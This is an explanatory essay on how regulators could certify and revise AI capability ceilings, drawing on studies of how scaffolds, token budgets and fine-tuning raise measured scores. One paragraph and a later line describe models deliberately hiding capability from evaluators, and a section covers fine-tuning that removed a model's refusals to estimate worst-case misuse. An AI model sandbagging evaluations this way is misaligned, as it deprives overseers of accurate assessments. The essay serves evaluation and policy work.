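# Revising a certified AI capability ceiling when later testing reveals more capability

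## What a certified capability ceiling is

A capability ceiling is the highest level of a named capability that a regulator attributes to an AI model when approving it, stated as a score on a specified test. A regulator would certify a ceiling when it allows a model onto the market because it has found that the model cannot do more than a stated amount of some dangerous or restricted work, such as breaking into computer networks or carrying out long software projects without supervision. Evaluators cannot observe this limit directly, so they infer it from tests, and later tests of the unchanged model often give higher scores.

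For example, how well GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did on SWE-bench Lite depended on its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act (some evaluators say "harness"). SWE-bench Lite is a collection of faults that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and has to write a repair that passes tests it never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

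Suppose a regulator had tested GPT-4 on SWE-bench with the early scaffold and approved it under a ceiling of 10%. A year later, somebody publishes the better scaffold, and the same model scores 28%. The approval was wrong from the day the regulator signed it, even though nobody has retrained the model and the developer has broken no condition. No regulator did this with GPT-4, but OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

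### The basic terms

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything else, such as the interface customers use and the model's calls to other programs. They add that no common distinction exists and that regulators will have to define one. The distinction matters a good deal for a ceiling because a scaffold is part of the system, not the model.

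A capability is the ability to do some kind of task, whether or not anyone has seen the model do it. Elicitation is getting the model to show that ability. Rewording the prompt takes the least work, and building a scaffold takes more. Testers can also raise the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the input, the output and the model's reasoning against that budget, and compares the usual tight limits to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as a model that could never have done the task.

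Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. According to Heim and Koessler, it usually takes about 1% of the computation of the main training run, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. It can also be used for elicitation, but it changes the model's weights, which causes a difficulty discussed below.

A safeguard, by contrast, stops users from reaching a capability without removing it from the model. One example is a classifier that screens each request and blocks the dangerous ones.

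### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with that prompt, scaffold and budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

The logic is short enough to write down. Let $S(w,e)$ be the average score that weights $w$ reach under elicitation method $e$, and let $E$ be every method that anybody might use. The model's capability is the best score available:

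$$C(w) = \max_{e \in E} S(w,e).$$

An evaluator can try only some of these methods, a set $T$ inside $E$, and reports the best result found. Because $T$ is part of $E$,

$$\max_{e \in T} S(w,e) \le C(w).$$

The measured score is therefore a lower bound on $C(w)$. Certifying a ceiling $K$ means claiming that $C(w) \le K$, so that no method in $E$, including those not yet invented, would produce a score above $K$. One score above $K$ is enough to refute this claim, which no number of failed attempts can prove.

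Evaluators also don't know how far the measured score lies below the true capability. Engineers can certify the load a wing will bear partly because their theory of the material extends to loads they have not applied. Evaluators of language models have no comparable theory, and Barnett and Thiergart find no principled way to tell whether a given effort has elicited all of a model's capability. A plateau in scores as the budget grows is not enough to show this, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of the model's memory can also produce one. They therefore present their own results, from budgets up to a thousand times the usual ones, as a lower bound on what simple methods elicit. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (the 2025 study of gpt-oss) aimed to find the worst that people could do with a model whose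 weights are public, but acknowledges that small training sets and basic tools might have left it short of the maximum.

A case from 2024 gives some support to this caution. The makers of a security test reported that language models did poorly on it and were unlikely to disrupt the field. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, then gave one of the same models a debugger, a code browser and room to reason, and the model solved nearly all of one part of the test.

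Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark for AI assistants, reaches a similar conclusion about scores from a single scaffold. A ceiling that stayed within its evidence would state that no method on a given list took the model above $K$. A regulator can check that statement, but it is much weaker than the assurance the public would take from the word "ceiling".

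The size of $E$ depends on the danger. The case for certifying a ceiling is strongest when the worry is misuse by people, because only the methods that people can find and afford count. Evaluators who are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, perhaps because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, could treat their own failure to elicit a capability as evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they think current evaluations fall short of it and that the advantage largely disappears once the weights leak or the developer publishes them. The case is even weaker when the worry is a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that its testers never found.

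A model might also conceal what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a proof for an idealised case in which the evaluator sees only the model's replies. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and accurately represents how the evaluator perceives, can work out what a weaker model would answer and give that answer. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must treat them alike, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. The evaluator can therefore detect a shortfall below its own level but may miss ability above it. More elicitation does not expose a model that conceals perfectly, and a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof shows that such concealment is possible but gives no reason to think that any approved model does it, and ordinary under-elicitation is enough to invalidate a ceiling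 without it.

### Four events that look like more capability

When someone reports that an approved model has scored above its ceiling, the regulator has to find out what happened before deciding what to do.

Later testing may reveal more capability because the weights have changed. McFadyen and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated networks from end to end. That result would have told a regulator very little about the older checkpoint, even if the regulator had approved it. A model with new weights is a new model even if it keeps the old name, so it needs a new or amended approval.

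Later testing may reveal more capability because elicitation has improved, even though the model's weights are the same. In July 2026 OpenAI changed two settings in the harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Revising a certified ceiling means responding to this kind of event. The approval turns out to be wrong even though the holder (the developer the regulator issued it to) has changed nothing. Because there is no new product, the regulator cannot simply refuse to extend the approval to one.

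A bypassed safeguard can look to outsiders much like a model exceeding its certified ceiling. A user finds a prompt that gets past the classifier, and the model does something the public had never seen it do. If the regulator already knew of the capability and relied on the safeguard to contain it, its estimate of the model was right and the safeguard failed. The remedy is a better safeguard, possibly with restricted access until the holder has installed one. This distinction only works if the evaluators measured the ceiling with the safeguards off. If they had tested the public version, they would have counted each refusal as a failure to do the task, and the bypass would look like a jump in ability.

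Finally, the test may have marked answers wrongly. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. One task required the exact wording of a warning message that was not in the fault report. On a cleaned set of 500 tasks, GPT-4o scored 33.2% with the best scaffold, against 16% on the original. Part of that gain could have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed impossible ones. Errors can also inflate scores. Glazunov and Brand found a shortcut in one part of their security test, and most scores fell when they closed it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the cleaned SWE-bench set "Flawed". A scoring error calls for repairing the test and re-scoring every model whose approval relied on it, which may be many models.

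Fine-tuning fits this scheme badly. On Mahran's account, if the bare model is what is being tested, a prompt or scaffold is just another input to it, while fine-tuning produces a different agent. Read strictly, this would put every fine-tuned result under changed weights. But an evaluator who fine-tunes a copy is often trying to find out what the approved weights are already close to doing, and if customers can fine-tune the model too, the regulator has in effect approved whatever they can easily turn it into. A workable rule is to classify results by which version is on the market. If the holder ships fine-tuned weights, they are a new model that it has to submit. If a tester fine-tunes the approved weights on a modest amount of data, the result is an elicitation finding about the old model. "Modest" is a matter of degree, and with enough further training a model will learn things it showed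 no trace of before.

Glazunov and Brand distinguished the cases by rerunning the original prompt before adding any tools. The scores were low and close to the published ones, so the later gain could not have come from a different model or marker. A regulator could likewise change one thing at a time if it had kept the approved weights, the old scaffold and the old marking rules.

### Approving a design and approving its operation

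Aviation authorities approve a machine and its use separately. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft model, and every aircraft of that model must match it. An airline also needs its own certificate, which covers matters such as crews, maintenance and routes. For AI, a design approval would cover the weights and the safeguards that ship with them. An operating approval would go to the deployer, the business that runs the model in its own product, and would cover the tools, budgets and users it allows. A ceiling belongs to the design approval, yet much elicitation happens in operation. A deployer with a better scaffold may roughly double a model's capability, whereas an airline cannot double an aircraft's range by rewriting its procedures.

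The test conditions can decide the result. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tests models both in a minimal harness common to all developers and in one that uses the memory features a developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the common harness and 99.9% in the other. A regulator could certify a ceiling for specified tools and a specified budget, and hold deployers to them through their operating approvals. This would restrict deployers who comply, but not a person with a stolen copy of the weights.

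Proposals to confine AI to limited tools would depend heavily on a ceiling. They would permit systems that do a bounded job, such as reading scans or checking code, and forbid or strictly license systems that can act widely on their own. Someone would have to decide which category each model belongs in. Training compute is easy to measure, but Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter, with capability evaluations helping to determine which safety measures a developer must take. A certified ceiling on autonomy could serve as that second test. If a new scaffold later turned a permitted tool into a capable agent, the model would cross the legal line without any retraining.

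As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to certify this kind of ceiling, though general accounts may have missed a statute that does. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but this does not produce an official finding about what a model cannot do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed an approval system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but it has not been adopted (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

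Any account of how to revise a ceiling has to draw on other industries and similar cases. Aviation authorities correct approved designs through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to fix an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. The backfit rule in US nuclear law limits the changes the regulator may impose on a plant it has already approved. The nearest case in AI is the June 2026 US order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline.

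## How much better elicitation raises measured capability

A regulator can tolerate a measured score slightly below what the model can do, but if the shortfall is large, a better test will show that the certified ceiling is too low. Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 found both small and large shortfalls. On one medical benchmark, using several hundred times the usual token budget added less than half a point. On a set of puzzle games, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 55% to nearly 100%.

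### Larger token budgets

The most systematic evidence on budgets comes from McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their main experiment tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. Each model made five independent attempts at every task under each set of conditions.

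The team departed from ordinary practice in three ways. In the main experiment it allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual figure. When a conversation grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it (a technique called compaction). A model could also reconsider its answer and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half only an acknowledgement.

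An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. This rule is lenient, but it suits a ceiling on hacking ability because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. It suits medical or scientific advice less well, because a user may not be able to pick out the correct answer.

The table shows how much scores rose on average from the top of the usual budget range to the full budget, and how many models' scores were still rising at the full budget.

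| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 6 of 6 |
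| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 3 of 6 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0 of 6 |
| Cyber CTFs (71 short hacking tasks) | not given | 50M | not given | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (simulated company network) | not given | 100M | not given | 3 of 5 |

"Still improving" has a precise meaning here. If $y(B)$ is the percentage of tasks solved by the time the model has used $B$ tokens, the team estimated the rate of improvement at the limit as

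$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

which is the number of points that a further tenfold increase would add if the recent trend continued. A curve counts as still rising if $g$ is at least 1. That is a low bar, because a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling clears it. A rising curve therefore tells a regulator that the test did not find the limit, but it doesn't tell the regulator that the limit is far away.

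The spread around the two large average gains is nearly as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts at the budgets evaluators already allow, which are in the millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts both benchmarks at 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% by 10 million. A published score is hard to place on such a curve unless the evaluator discloses the token budget, and 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed gave no token limit.

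A ceiling would matter most in cybersecurity, where scores depend strongly on the token budget. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran part of their private test suites with unusually large budgets. AISI tested budgets of up to 50 million tokens and found that each doubling added roughly the same number of points. The model solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond its ability.

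A run at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the later suite would cost about $3,550 per model. An attacker with one target pays far less than an evaluator who has to cover the whole suite.

AISI found the same pattern on longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break and an industrial control system that takes seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill. The gain is almost certainly relative, because a rise of 59 percentage points would have put the best model's average on the company network at about 29 steps, and the best single run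 completed only 22. On the industrial system, the latest models still averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep token budgets small. AISI explains that many older models levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so extra tokens mostly led to more of the same failures. The models that AISI and Irregular tested from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets ten to fifty times the typical setting.

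Task length explains much of the rest. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, found the cheapest successful run for each, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $h$ the human time, the data fit

$$T \propto h^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

so a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times the tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For an older model this hardly matters, because it would have failed those tasks anyway. A newer model might have finished them, and for that model the budget, not the ability, sets the score. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI now thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

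Giving a model more tokens greatly increases its measured capability. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best current models, this was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gain more from the larger budget, so it also makes the field appear to be advancing faster. The fitted trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

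McFadyen and colleagues broke the improvement between model generations into its parts. Newer models solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks, and on all but HealthBench they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four. The rank correlation between a model's release date and how steeply its score climbed once it had begun to succeed was 0.94 on the hacking tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It was only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

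An allowance for later elicitation can therefore go out of date even if the regulator set it correctly at first. On FrontierMath, GPT-5, from August 2025, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. A regulator that based its allowance on GPT-5's curve would probably have left too little room for GPT-5.4 seven months later. This argument is strong for hacking and mathematics but weak for medicine.

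Newer models' larger gains from extra budget apply more to one long attempt than to many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten fresh attempts and counted a success if any of them worked. On all five benchmarks in the main experiment, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the later models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An allowance based on how much older models gain from repeated attempts might therefore be too large for a new model, and one based on their gains from longer attempts might be too small.

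### Scaffolds and harnesses

A regulator can at least write a token budget into an approval as a number. Scaffolds differ in kind, and it is harder to predict what a better one would add.

For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace gave five models the same 139 questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. GAIA questions require a model to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and using a tool. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor that carries out each step and a rater that checks the result, with the same model filling all three roles. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

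Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point difference excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in the provider's software, and counting those attempts as failures cuts the largest gap between scaffolds to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools (a full web browser instead of a search function, and no text editor), which may explain part of the difference. The cause matters little for a certified ceiling, because a user can change the tools as easily as the way the scaffold organises the work, but it matters a lot for forecasting what the next scaffold will add.

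Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for the small model Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. GPT-5.5's gaps were only 4 to 6 points, so a regulator could not have applied the figure for one developer's model to another's. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

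The largest difference between harnesses is in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in a harness that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% without the harness at maximum effort, and 99.9% with the harness at "high", a lower setting. With effort held constant, the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum, from 54.8% to 99.9% at high, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low.

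The better harness produced these gains without higher spending. At maximum effort it cost about $17,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the standard one, and it used about half as many tokens on the games that Astra solved in both. A regulator that fixed a token budget but ignored memory would have missed all of these gains.

OpenAI had already found the same cause behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on these games. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support this finding. The effect may be this large only in these games, where a player learns the rules by remembering what earlier moves did. It would be rash to expect the same change to add 36 points on a test of laboratory knowledge, for example.

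Harness differences also make it easy to misread progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the harness with memory and Sol's from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the standard harness is still very large, but about 37 points of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

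### Fine-tuning to estimate the worst case

Fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot control what people do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how an OpenAI team tried to make the company's gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible before the model's release in August 2025. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

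The team first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants, to stop gpt-oss refusing harmful requests. They then trained the model on biology tasks, letting it use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises, letting it use a browser and a command line.

Biology scores rose clearly. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that weakness. The team attributes most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. A refusal is a safeguard, so a ceiling measured with safeguards off would already have included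 the gain from removing refusals. The jump from zero therefore greatly overstates how much ability the training added.

In cybersecurity the gains were within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. The team also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful runs and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but nothing added more than four points. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once. The model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

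According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI was judging its own product by its own thresholds, although the paper states its limits fairly openly.

The result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but it may not carry over to other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which presumably left less for an attacker to add. The failures the team describes also resemble those AISI blames for the early plateaus of older models. A newer model that manages its time well might respond better to the same training.

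### When more elicitation adds little or lowers the score

The clearest plateau was on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. Medical conversations give it little to check against. In cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level on The Last Ones and Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI also cites results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. These results suggest that gains at very large budgets may not hold for all software work.

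But a plateau under one method can disappear under another. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as beating the median score across all attempts. This helps in practice only if someone can recognise the best answer. Even so, an evaluator who had seen only the plateau would have concluded too much from it. When the OpenAI team tried a related method on gpt-oss, taking the most common of many answers to biology questions, the score did not rise.

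Elicitation can also lower scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions, about half its best result, when the scaffold planned everything in advance. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 35.2% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness with reasoning turned off, but 17.5% with a little reasoning. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

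These cases show that an evaluator can underestimate a model by putting all the effort into a single elaborate scaffold, though they don't lower estimates of what a model can do. An evaluator who tested Haiku only with the advance planner could have certified a ceiling of 30%, which the model exceeded with the simplest scaffold in the study. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, in which case every figure in these studies would be too low.

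### How far one model's score rises after release

None of these studies measures how much a fixed model's score rises in the years after its release as people find better ways to use it, which is what a regulator setting a ceiling would most like to know. They compare several methods within a short period, or successive models under the same method. For example, the 2-hour and 14-hour estimates show what a bigger budget adds today, but not what methods invented later would add.

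The closest evidence comes from single cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI retested it after release, and GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite rose about tenfold between an early scaffold and a later one. People publish such cases because the change is striking, so averaging them would exaggerate the typical rise. A proper estimate would require keeping the weights of a large sample of models and retesting them each year with the best methods then available. It would also require unpublished tasks, because developers can tune scaffolds to a public benchmark even when the model's weights never change.

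## Setting the ceiling, its margin and its retest triggers

A regulator setting a ceiling has to allow for later gains that it can't predict well. It can write the approval so that later results are comparable with the original test, leave a gap between the measured score and the ceiling, and decide in advance when the holder must test again.

The closest thing to a template is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its part on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the Code, the developer itself divides each main risk into measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains to the EU's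 AI Office why the risk is acceptable. The lowest unreached tier works much like a ceiling, so the Code's rules on margins and updates are a useful starting point for a regulator that certifies one.

### What the approval has to record

The approval should identify the weights exactly, for example by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A product name is too imprecise. Under the Code, one "model" can have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the most advanced, least safeguarded and most widely used versions are generally assessed together. This makes sense for assessing risk, since any of them could do harm, but a regulator needs each version listed separately to trace a surprising score to its cause.

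Someone also has to keep a copy of the weights, because nobody could repeat the original test if the developer deleted them after retiring the model. The Code requires developers to keep documentation for at least ten years after release, but the documents it lists cover the architecture, evaluations and safeguards, not the weights.

The test needs a version number, a fixed set of tasks or a rule for drawing them, and marking rules. The approval must also specify how to combine several attempts at one task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reported methods with the Code, includes "pass@5" results from tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under that rule, a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 12% chance of success on each attempt would pass about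 47% of tasks, because $1 - 0.88^5 \approx 0.47$. With one attempt per task it would pass about 12%, so whether it exceeds a 30% ceiling depends on which rule the regulator specifies.

The regulator should keep the scaffold's code and settings, including how it handles memory, because memory settings alone moved some ARC-AGI-3 scores by more than 30 points. It should also record the tools and the token budget per attempt. The Code asks for much of this. Developers must describe how they elicited the model and scored the tests, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what the test looked like but would often miss an occasional fault. If a software error spoiled 5% of runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 23% of the time.

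It is harder to decide how much fine-tuning to allow. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability, by making behaviours within a model's "accessible support" (roughly, those it can already reach) more reliable, from creating one by bringing new behaviours within reach. A ceiling should cover only elicitation. However, testers can't list every behaviour a model can reach, so the approval needs a measurable substitute, such as a limit on computation.

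One candidate for the limit on further training is the computation that fine-tuning usually takes, about 1% of that used in the original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed methods of improving finished models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that some needed less than 0.01%. A limit on computation doesn't restrict what the model is taught, and a small set of secret laboratory protocols might teach it something it could not have worked out. The approval should therefore restrict the kind of training data as well as the amount.

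The regulator should record the number of runs, the number of distinct tasks and the method of calculating the confidence bound, which is the highest true score reasonably consistent with the results. The Code mentions large enough samples and repeated runs as evidence of sound testing, but it sets no minimum. It also requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, which must match what likely misusers could do and how customers will probably use the model. Because the state of the art changes, the approval should list the elicitation methods the testers tried and the date.

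### A ceiling on the model or on the configuration

The regulator must also decide what the ceiling covers. A model ceiling covers the weights under any elicitation method in the set $E$. A configuration ceiling covers only the methods available to users of the approved product, a smaller set $D$:

$$\max_{e \in E} S(w,e) \le K \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{e \in D} S(w,e) \le K.$$

Even $D$ contains many methods, because users can reword their prompts however they like. The table shows which later findings would breach each kind of ceiling if the regulator measured both with safeguards off.

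| Later finding | Model ceiling | Configuration ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt takes the approved product above $K$ | Breached | Breached |
| A researcher's new scaffold takes the same weights above $K$ | Breached | Intact unless users of the product can add the scaffold |
| A token budget above the approved limit gives a score above $K$ | Breached | Intact while the limit holds |
| Modest fine-tuning takes a copy above $K$ | Breached if within the fine-tuning allowance | Intact unless customers can fine-tune |
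| The holder adds a tool and the product scores above $K$ | Breached | Outside the approval, so the holder needed permission first |
| A user bypasses a safeguard but the score stays below $K$ | Intact | Intact, though the safeguard has failed |
| The holder ships new weights that score above $K$ | Outside the approval | Outside the approval |

A configuration ceiling is much easier to support with evidence, but it gives less protection. It would give almost none for a model whose weights anyone can download, because each user chooses the configuration. Even if the holder keeps the weights on its own servers, a customer with API access can usually build a scaffold around the model. The holder can limit the length of each request but may not notice that a thousand requests belong to one attack. A configuration ceiling works best for a finished product with fixed tools, such as software that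 reads medical scans.

The regulator could instead set a ceiling for a specified attacker. The Code does something similar for theft of model weights, where one class of attacker has the skill of about ten experienced security professionals, several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could certify that a team with the same resources would not elicit capability above $K$ from the model. This claim is narrower than one covering any method, and easier to test, but if a better scaffold became public, the same team could easily use it to breach the ceiling. The Code's recitals take a similar middle course by applying the safety chapter to models and not systems, while saying that developers should consider foreseeable software and computing resources when they assess a model.

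For a dangerous capability, the specified attacker seems the best basis for the ceiling, with a separate configuration limit to enforce against deployers.

### Measuring later gains in training compute

The margin is the gap between the measured score and the ceiling. It has to cover chance variation in the test, which can be estimated statistically, and later improvements in elicitation, which are much harder to estimate. The Code requires a safety margin that takes account of capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but it gives no figure or formula.

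Davidson and colleagues tried to put different improvements on a common scale. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different advances, so they asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. To estimate it:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained as efficiently as possible with computation $C$, without the improvement.
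2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same computation, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation $C'$ that would reach $p^*$ without the improvement.
4. Divide to get the gain, $C'/C$.

For example, Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's developers had used about 20 times as much computation to train it. The compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. Most of the values from 2023 were above 5, and many were above 20:

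| Method | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of original training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None |
| LATS agent | A scaffold with memory and a search over possible answers | Over 10 on a coding test | None |
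| Verification | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% |
| Process-based feedback | A verifier trained on each step of an answer | About 8 on a mathematics test | About 0.001% |

These historical values don't describe current models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they took their figures from papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. Developers have since built many of these methods into their products, so a regulator can't assume the same gains are still available. Heim and Koessler cite a range of 5 to 20 from this literature.

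A regulator can't multiply a test score by a compute-equivalent gain, because the gain measures training computation. It first has to know how the score rises with computation. If each tenfold increase adds $b$ points, an improvement with gain $G$ adds about

$$\Delta p = b \log_{10} G.$$

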